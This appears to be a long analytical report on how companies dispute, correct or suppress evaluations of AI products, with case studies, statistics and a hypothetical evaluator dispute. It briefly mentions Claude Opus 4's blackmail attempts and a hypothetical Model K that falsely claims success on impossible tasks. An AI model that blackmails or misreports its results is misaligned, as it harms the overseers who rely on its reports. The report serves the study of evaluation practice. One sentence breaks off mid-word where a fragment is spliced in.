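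The researchers ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May and published the extended results.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Thomson Reuters had been confident that its main product would do well. The product was more than twice as accurate as the substitute, but it also hallucinated almost twice as often. LawSites reported the hallucinations in its headline, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). LexisNexis's lead in accuracy shrank from a factor of 3.6 to about 1.5. The company was right to ask for the change, although it didn't help much.

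With 202 questions, the standard errors of the hallucination rates are about 3.3 percentage points for Westlaw and 2.6 for Lexis+ AI. The 16-point gap between them is nearly four times their combined error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap may exist because Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which left more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers and made mistakes at the same rate per word, about 26% of them would contain one, so length would explain roughly half the gap.

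Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) partly agree. They write in the journal version of the study that they chose hard questions to test the companies' claims, and that their figures don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use.

Still, unusual questions probably can't explain the whole difference. The Westlaw tool answered about 85 of the 202 questions accurately. Eighty were general legal research questions, the tool's main purpose. If it had answered 90% of those accurately, or 72, it would have answered only about 13 of the other 122 accurately. Yet 22 of those 122 contained a false premise, and the researchers found the tool quite capable of handling such questions. Most likely, either it also scored well below 90% on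 the general questions, or the company's graders accepted answers that the Stanford team would have rejected. Thomson Reuters could clear this up by publishing its questions and grades.

In the terms used for other reports, this was a correction, because the main claim that the tools still hallucinate survived. The researchers also rechecked every answer they had marked as a hallucination, which changed almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the university's article about the study, ends with a dated note about the added product. (It gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34%, slightly above the paper's 33%.)

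### Amazon and the face analysis audit

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, published an audit of commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three such products in 2017, using portraits of members of parliament chosen to balance gender and skin type. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

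| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% |

Amazon's overall figure combines groups with very different results. According to VentureBeat, Amazon's product, Rekognition, misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women as men, while Microsoft's product misclassified 1.5%.

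The audit mainly examined how companies respond to bad publicity, as FedScoop points out. All three companies named in the earlier study released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. The researchers hadn't shared the photographs with any company, so the improvement can't come from training on the test. Publicity probably helped, but the audit can't show by how much. It has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier study didn't name and which may also have been improving.

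Amazon answered within a day. AWS, the Amazon cloud computing business that sells Rekognition, called the paper misleading and raised several objections in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

One of Amazon's objections was that the paper used facial analysis as a stand-in for facial recognition, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*. Facial analysis describes a face, for instance by guessing its gender, while facial recognition compares faces to check whether they belong to the same person. Amazon was right about the distinction, since a 31% error rate in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women doesn't mean that police would match 31% of them to the wrong person. The paper's use of the phrase "facial recognition products" made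 the two easy to confuse. But the error rates were for gender classification, which Amazon also sold. Buolamwini replied that police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

Amazon also objected that the paper didn't make clear which confidence threshold it had used. Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each answer, and a customer can ignore answers below a chosen score. Suppose it mislabels 31 of 100 photographs of darker-skinned women, and a stricter threshold then removes 40 of the 100 answers. If 21 of the removed answers were wrong, 10 errors remain among 60 answers, and the error rate falls to 17%. If only 5 were wrong, 26 errors remain, and the rate rises to 43%. A threshold therefore helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence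 scores than right ones. Buolamwini made this point when she said that a wrong answer can still have a high confidence score.

The paper should have stated the threshold it used, since other researchers would need it to repeat the test. But the omission doesn't show that a stricter threshold would have removed the gap between groups. Amazon could have tested this at its preferred threshold and published the error rates for women and men of each skin type.

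In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's facial recognition software, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs. Wood (2018), an AWS executive, objected in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% instead of the 99% that Amazon recommended for police. But Amazon's recommendations were hard to follow. *About Face*, from POGO, a group that monitors the US government, cites an Amazon blog post about a police client that showed a threshold of 85%. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it didn't follow the recommendation. Testing at the default threshold is realistic when customers don't change it.

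The evidence Amazon offered was weaker than its objections. FedScoop reports that Amazon tried an updated version on similar parliamentary photographs, with a threshold of 99%, and found no false matches. That tested recognition, which Amazon had said people shouldn't confuse with the task in the audit. Amazon did tell VentureBeat that the updated version guessed gender equally well across ethnic groups, but this was an internal test. Results from a newer version also don't refute measurements of the older one. Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the update.

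Raji and Buolamwini did not withdraw their results, and later republished the same figures. According to Biometric Update's *Specific issues in artificial intelligence and biometrics brought up by Amazon controversies*, other researchers wrote a letter that criticised Amazon's response to outside tests and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to the police. At the end of 2019, NIST found that many recognition programs also made more errors for some demographic groups, so the audit's concern extended to recognition, the task that Amazon had called separate. NIST's finding doesn't give an error rate for Rekognition.

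In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition for a year. It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to regulate the technology, and it didn't concede that the audit was right. Many of Amazon's critics had demanded such a ban, but the ban doesn't show whether the audit's 31% figure was correct.

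### A vendor's number for AI in ransomware

Thomson Reuters and Amazon objected to results that made their products look bad, but in 2025 outsiders attacked a claim that made a company's business look more necessary. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", in which software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity services. The paper urged executives to adopt defenses that use AI.

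The authors had 2,811 recorded attacks from 2023 and 2024, and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. The table beside this figure lists eight groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272:

$$815+548+314+189+155+93+84+74=2{,}272$$

The paper counted every attack by a group labelled as using AI as an AI attack, whether or not the attack itself involved AI.

The labels were also doubtful. For four of the eight groups, including the two largest, the table cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these advisories mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 attacks. Without them, 565 attacks remain, and the share drops from 81% to 20%. Even that figure assumes that the other four groups used AI in every attack.

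The paper also presented WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both spread automatically, but through ordinary programming. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had helped stop WannaCry, mocked the paper's methods. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the paper read like marketing.

The paper was dated April 2025, and a trade publication repeated its figure in September. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic wasn't theoretical. Wider criticism came at the end of October. MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

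The critics' objection was sound, and MIT Sloan was right to withdraw the paper. The 80% figure was the paper's main claim and appeared in its subtitle. To support it, MIT Sloan would have had to find out how criminals carried out each attack, not just recount the same list of groups. MIT Sloan changed the blog post's title, but it should also have told people who had quoted the old figure why they should stop. Pixel Envy's headline, *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, refers to this lack of explanation.

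The critics could rebut the 80% figure without knowing the true percentage, but Beaumont went further than that and wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He cited what companies that respond to attacks usually find, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Those findings are good evidence that most attacks don't depend on AI, but they can't show that no group uses it, for instance to write malware. One of the paper's other sources described a small group, Funksec, as doing just that.

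Safe Security's interest in the number was a good reason to check it, but the paper's own table and footnotes provided the decisive evidence.

### Licenses that forbid publishing results

All three disputes began with a published result, but some companies write contracts that prevent publication. The best-known example comes from databases. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, tested several database programs with his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill and found that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and said "You have to fire this guy," but the university did not fire him.

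Oracle then added a license term barring customers from publishing benchmark results without its approval. Other vendors copied the term, which people now call a DeWitt clause. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes Microsoft's version for its SQL Server database, which requires users to get "prior written approval" before disclosing a benchmark result to anyone else.

If Model K's license contained such a clause, the non-profit could run its 200 tasks and use the result to choose its own software, but it would need the maker's consent to publish the 62% figure. Wheeler argues in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* that many researchers don't begin a test they know they can't publish. In such cases, an outsider looking for suppressed evaluations would find nothing, because none was written.

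Some researchers avoid the DeWitt clause by leaving out the products' names. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) calls the clause a main reason why so many comparisons involve anonymous systems. Buyers can't use these comparisons to choose a product. Anonymity also spares companies the public embarrassment that may have pushed Microsoft, Megvii and IBM to improve their face analysis.

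Vendors have reason to worry that a careless or hostile tester could set up a database badly and publish a slow result, and that customers might never hear the explanation. But a vendor could require testers to publish their settings so that others can repeat the test. A right to refuse approval also blocks careful tests. Databricks, itself a database vendor, dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021. PlanetScale used to have one too. Dicken, who works there, accepts in *Transparency in benchmarking* that no benchmark can tell a customer exactly how a database will perform, but he considers fair ones useful.

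American law limits these clauses but doesn't clearly ban them. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a similar term, after the state's attorney general sued. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 makes it illegal for standard contracts to restrict customers' reviews. The act covers only contracts imposed on an individual who had no real chance to negotiate (Mitchell, 2021, *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting*). It may therefore protect a researcher who clicks "accept" but may not protect a university or company that negotiated its license.

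### Terms of service, suspended accounts and lawsuits

Many AI products run on the company's own servers, so the company can also enforce its terms by closing an account. Safety testers are especially likely to lose access this way. To find out whether Model K helps people build weapons, a tester has to send it requests that its maker forbids, and an automatic filter may not distinguish the tester from a criminal. A suspension halfway through leaves the test incomplete, and reporting a flaw to the company may reveal which account to close. In late 2023 the image generator Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he posted images showing that it could closely imitate frames from well-known films. He opened new accounts to continue, and Midjourney banned those too.

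Terms of use can also limit a test without stopping it. LexisNexis prohibits automated access, which is one reason the Stanford team used only 202 questions, according to Magesh and colleagues. That sample was large enough to establish a 16-point gap but would be too small to distinguish two tools 5 points apart.

A company can also sue. In the United States, it might claim that the tester broke a contract or violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Even if the claim is weak, a small non-profit would have to pay lawyers before a judge decides, so the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to make it drop the report. Readers rarely learn when this happens. Thomson Reuters and Amazon answered their critics in blog posts, which is much better for readers because they can compare the objections with the study.

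### The safe-harbor proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI developers voluntarily make two commitments, one legal and one technical. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and in the public interest, provided that they follow established rules for disclosing security flaws. The technical commitment is a promise not to close their accounts for that research. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue could still stop their work by cutting off their access.

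The hard part is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. A criminal trying to get around a model's safeguards could claim to be a researcher, so a company can't exempt everyone who says so. But if the company decides alone, it can declare that a researcher with an embarrassing result acted in bad faith. The proposal therefore treats it as the most important condition that the decision not be "at the sole discretion" of the company. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion in their policies. An independent reviewer could settle disputed cases, preferably before seeing the results.

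Developers don't seem to have adopted these protections as a general standard by 2026. Most of the developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey that year still had terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. That autumn, more than 200 researchers were still asking for protection from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead given particular evaluators, such as METR, access under individual agreements. This access is far deeper than a safe harbor would provide, but the agreements don't help a professor or an artist with an ordinary account.

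A safe harbor would also have done little for the Stanford team in the spring of 2024. Thomson Reuters declined three requests for its Westlaw tool, then provided it once the criticism had become public or was about to. It didn't threaten to sue the researchers or close their accounts. A promise not to punish testers helps only those who can get the product, and at that time the company was selling the tool to law firms but not offering it to universities for research.

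## Do commercial incentives change what is published and corrected?

LexisNexis advertised one figure from the Stanford study of legal research tools while it disputed another. Many companies would likewise repeat favorable results and look for mistakes in unfavorable ones. If this happens often enough, published results can be misleading overall even when every correction is accurate. Researchers have measured how commercial interests affect factory inspections and drug trials. The evidence on AI is thinner, and the best of it concerns scores that companies never published.

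### What a company gains from a score

A high score for repairing software helps Model K's maker sell the model. It also lifts the model in the rankings, which many customers check instead of reading reports. Investors see the same numbers, so a good score is worth most in the months before a company raises money or offers shares to the public. But a share offering makes it riskier to exaggerate, because investors can sue over misleading claims.

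It is harder to tell what a company wants from a test of dangerous abilities. If a test finds that Model K can help a beginner make a poison, the company may have to delay the release under a law or its own safety policy, so it has reason to prefer a low score. But a test showing that Model K can break into well-defended networks also shows customers that the model is very capable, and it may interest a government that wants such tools. A large developer might welcome strict rules if its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Safe Security, which helped write the paper on AI in ransomware, sold protection against the threat the paper described.

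A company can also gain from publishing bad news about itself. When Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts, it got a lot of attention and gave readers a reason to trust its more flattering results. Commercial motives could explain publishing the result for publicity or hiding it for profit, so the fact that they fit what happened isn't evidence for anything. Anyone who uses a company's interests as evidence should first say which result the company would have wanted from that particular test.

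Evaluators have interests too. A striking result attracts journalists and donors, and a leaderboard needs developers to keep supplying models.

### Honest corrections that add up to a bias

Suppose a model's true score is 50 and many evaluators test it. Each makes one mistake. Half of them publish 45 and the other half 55, so the average is correct. The developer then challenges only the low reports. The evaluators check, find real mistakes and correct each 45 to 50. The reports of 55 remain uncorrected, so the average rises to 52.5.

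| What happens after publication | Low reports | High reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks anything | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Evaluators correct only the low reports | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Evaluators withdraw only the low reports | Gone | 55 | 55 |
| Evaluators correct both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Withdrawing the low reports doubles the bias, because readers then see only the reports that are too high.

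The example assumes that errors in both directions are equally common and equally large. It also assumes that the developer challenges every low report, that each correction removes the whole error, and that nobody else examines the high reports. To relax the last assumptions, let $q$ be the share of low reports that evaluators correct and $r$ the share of high ones:

$$\text{average} = 50 + 2.5\,(q - r)$$

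The bias depends on the difference between the two shares, not on the total amount of checking. An evaluator that rechecks a random fifth of its reports adds no bias. But if the developer also challenges every low report, $q$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.2, and the average is still 52.

If the evaluators ignored the developer, the average would return to 50, but known errors would stay in place. Each report would then be wrong by 5 points, compared with 2.5 on average after the one-sided corrections. It is better to accept the valid challenges and search just as hard for errors in the reports with high scores.

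Correcting only the scores that are too low can make the average more accurate if most errors lower scores. Truncated answers and wrong answer keys usually lower a score, while leaked tasks and undetected cheating raise it. If the true score is 50, and 80% of reports are 5 points too low and the rest 5 points too high, the average is 47. Correcting only the low reports raises it to 51, which is closer to the true score. When all errors are the same size, correcting only the low reports improves the average if more than two-thirds of the reports are too low.

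Even a small bias in each score can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally good models each have one report, which reads 45 or 55 with equal probability. If only one developer challenges low scores, and each challenged score is corrected to 50, its model scores higher than the other half of the time and lower a quarter of the time. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wants to look safe would challenge high scores instead, and its average would fall to 47.5.

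None of this requires bad faith, because engineers naturally investigate a score that looks too low and accept one that looks good. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in this way, since it concentrated on tasks that models often failed. However, OpenAI's changes to the Astra announcement went in both directions.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether a different arrangement would produce different reports. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

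- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

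The new rules cut those false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new ones, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

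The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at those factories but not at the others. That suggests the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, repeat visits alone would do little if factories could still hire auditors with a reputation for leniency.

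### Drug trials and their sponsors

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether studies of drugs and medical devices favor the companies that pay for them. The 2017 edition of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues), combined results from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Its literature search ended in 2015. In the table, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 other studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did.

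| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not stated |

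The usual checks of a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment.

In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases studies. The review's own grades don't support a claim that strong. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, in which case sponsored trials would show better results even if nobody had interfered with them.

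Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials that compared it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, and in only one of the three trials that had other funding. Three trials are too few to prove anything, but Oostrom assembled many such comparisons and found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

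When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, much of the sponsors' advantage disappeared. The sponsored trials resembled the others in length, dose and the kinds of patients enrolled. So each published trial may have been reasonably honest, and the misleading impression came mainly from the choice of which ones to publish.

From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless researchers had registered it in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. The sponsors' advantage was smaller after that, but other rules and attitudes changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause.

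Researchers could find the missing results because someone other than the sponsor had kept a record. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a comparison of 274 trial plans from a Danish ethics committee with the reports that followed. Statistical significance affected whether a result was reported. The tr

investigators denied suppressing data, despite clear evidence that they had. Two papers in 2008 made similar comparisons using the American drug regulator's files.

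### From factories and drugs to AI

The trial in Gujarat supports a general worry that a company allowed to choose its own evaluator can pass over a strict one. It would be wrong to apply the 29% figure to AI evaluators, because it comes from a market in which auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the work, and nothing comparable has come to light about evaluators such as METR or Epoch AI. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it tests, although it has acknowledged that it thinks about future access. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

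Random assignment and central payment would also need someone with the power to impose them. A factory in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, but an AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could usually refuse the evaluator access.

Repeat measurements are a relatively easy check to adopt. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests without telling the first which ones. The second evaluator would need the same snapshot of the model and the same harness. Even then, two careful runs can differ by several points, so paying evaluators for close agreement on a small test would partly reward luck.

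The most useful lesson from drug research is that unpublished results can matter more than faulty methods. Choosing which results to publish is probably easier in AI. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, according to Oostrom, whereas a developer can often run a benchmark on ten versions of a model in a few days and report the best. Developers don't usually file a plan with an ethics committee or send all their results to a regulator, so outsiders have no complete list of results to compare with the published ones.

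Anyone can run a public benchmark on a model that is on sale, which is far easier than repeating a drug trial. A developer that exaggerates its score on such a benchmark therefore risks being caught quickly. It would take much less risk by staying silent about an unfavorable internal test that nobody outside the company can repeat.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that is 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of their contests.

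Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

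The more versions a developer tries, the higher the best one will score. If the scores of $N$ versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best should exceed the average by about

$$c_N \times s, \qquad c_{10}\approx 1.5,\quad c_{20}\approx 1.9,\quad c_{27}\approx 2.0$$

The best of 27 versions would score about 50 points above their average if the spread were 25 points, but only 10 points above it if the spread were 5. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores that Meta kept private, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained.

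They estimated the possible gain with a simulation instead. The main text of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since the gain from ten versions can't exceed the gain from 20. Arena had objected to a claim of 100 points or more, so the researchers probably lowered the number in one place and forgot to change it in the other.

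Arena objected that the paper's choice of spread was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing luck with real differences between versions. With 3,000 votes in close contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's estimate of 11, so that estimate seems to cover only luck. Arena is right that new votes remove luck, but they don't remove a version's real advantage over the others.

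Singh and colleagues also tested both kinds of gain on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, but a developer could still have published the score that was higher by chance. With two identical copies, this would add about 6 points on average, less than the 17-point gap here. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

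Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is a good thing. This is fair if the developer then releases that version, and if the votes reflect what its customers need. Neither is certain. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the kinds of questions popular on Arena. Private tests also give a developer more of those questions to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. (Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human votes.)

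In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version from the one it gave users, "optimized for conversationality". If so, the score could have been accurate for the version tested and still misled buyers, and collecting more votes would not have fixed the problem.

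Both sides had a commercial interest in this dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than its rivals' models. They disclosed this in the paper. Arena depends on large developers for the models that visitors come to try. It denied favoring them and said that any developer could test as many versions as its system could handle, under a policy it had published in March 2024. Even if that is true, the policy may have helped mainly the companies that knew to ask.

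### What Arena changed

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 deal with several of the complaints. According to Arena, a score from votes collected before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

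Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from the voting. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing without any announcement, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. It now logs changes to its method as well. (The log's own history is a little unclear. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, in its September 2025 edition, dates the log from that month, and the 2026 edition dates it from July.)

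But Arena did not adopt the change Singh and colleagues considered crucial, which was to publish every score permanently. A developer can still test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw any it doesn't like. There is a reasonable case for allowing this, because developers need feedback on unfinished models and might stop using Arena if every failed experiment became public. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses and suggest limiting it, for example to three versions at a time.

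Arena could also show, beside the published score, how many versions the developer tested privately. Readers would then know whether the score came from the only attempt or the best of 27, and the developer would not have to reveal anything about the other 26.

### Counting corrections and withdrawals

Singh and colleagues studied scores that companies kept from being published, while Reuel and colleagues' large collection for *Evaluation Cards* contains only published results. Neither study measured how often companies get a published evaluation corrected or withdrawn. Calculating a withdrawal rate would require counting every request, including those evaluators refused. Public disputes are a poor substitute for that count because a company that quietly gets what it wants has no reason to start one.

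A good log of corrections would at least let an evaluator test for one-sided checking. Suppose it has made 40 corrections to the scores of companies that give it early access, and 30 of them raised the score. If errors were equally common in both directions, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But errors that make scores too low may be more common. The evaluator could compare these corrections with those for companies it has no contact with. If only 20 of 40 raised the score there, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the evaluator should look for overlooked errors in the high scores of the companies that give it access. METR and Epoch AI have published far fewer corrections than this, so the test would be of little use to them for now.

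## What should an evaluator do when asked to change or withdraw a report?

A log of corrections can expose one-sided checking only if it records who asked for each change. AI evaluators have no settled procedure for handling requests to change or withdraw a report, but published rules cover some of the steps, including who decides, what a company may remove and what readers should be told about removals.

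### One letter with three complaints

Suppose the non-profit tests the next version of Model K before its release, under an agreement that also gives it some of the company's internal documents. It sets the model 400 impossible tasks and checks whether the model admits failure in its final message. A grading program marks 96 of the messages as false claims of success, and the non-profit publishes a report with the headline "Model K falsely claims success on 24% of impossible tasks". In the report, it calls the result alarming. It also prints the formula the company used in training to reward short final messages, which it identifies as a likely cause. The company had reviewed the draft but overlooked the formula.

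A week later the company sends a letter demanding that the non-profit withdraw the report. The company lists 30 messages that it says the program misread, objects to the word "alarming", and says the formula is a trade secret. It ends the letter by mentioning that it will soon choose evaluators for its next model.

The non-profit should log the letter, including its last sentence, on the day it arrives, and then handle the three complaints separately. The formula is the most urgent because more people copy it every day. The non-profit can cover it with a visible, dated mark before deciding anything, since hiding it for a few weeks does readers little harm even if the claim of secrecy turns out to be false.

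An evaluator should look quickly at the evidence before adding a warning about the score. Otherwise, any company could get a warning attached to any report just by sending a letter. Here the non-profit opens five of the 30 messages, finds a plain admission of failure in four, and posts a note that it is checking the grading.

### Rechecking the score

*Independence and Safeguards*, UMass Chan Medical School's published policy for assessing systems on clinical scenarios, lets applicants supply factual corrections but not control the ratings or conclusions. That rule suits the list of 30 messages. The policy also has assessors fix their scoring criteria before they review any of the system's output.

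The non-profit can do the same by first writing down what counts as a false claim of success. Two reviewers who did not work on the report then grade all 400 messages in random order, without knowing which ones the company listed. They find that the program misclassified 24 of the 30 listed messages. They also find ten false claims that the program had marked as honest, which the company had no reason to mention.

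| Which changes the non-profit accepts | False claims | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 24% |
| The company's whole list | 66 | 16.5% |
| Only the 24 valid complaints | 72 | 18% |
| The 24 valid complaints and the ten new errors | 82 | 20.5% |

The report's main claim, that the model often says it succeeded when it failed, still holds. The evaluator should publish a correction with a new headline rather than agree to the company's demand to withdraw the report.

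At six minutes a message, each reviewer needs 40 hours for this. A quicker method is to check the company's 30 and a random 100 of the 304 messages that the program passed. If that sample contained three false claims, the estimate for all 304 would be about nine, with a 95% interval from roughly three to 26. The corrected share could then be from about 19% to 24.5%, and the non-profit couldn't be sure that its original 24% was too high. In this case the full check is worth the 80 hours.

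The company may ask for the whole test to do its own check. The non-profit should share the messages in dispute but keep the remaining tasks secret if it wants to use them again. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that people can't fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator has too little privacy.

An outside reviewer, whom the non-profit named before any dispute began, should make the final decision. At UMass Chan a clinical director has the last word on clinical conclusions, but the non-profit's director probably approved the original report and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. The authors and the company can explain their reasoning to the reviewer, but neither should have a vote.

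### What the September letter would let a company decide

The most detailed public demands about control over reports are in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that researchers signed in September. The forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Its letter sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay nothing that depends on the findings.
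- Companies admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies don't retaliate against unflattering findings, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
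- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These conditions are demanding. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before the two had settled what Faculty could see and how it would report. A large consultancy may well have other dealings with an AI company, and the letter would rule it out as an evaluator if those dealings were significant.

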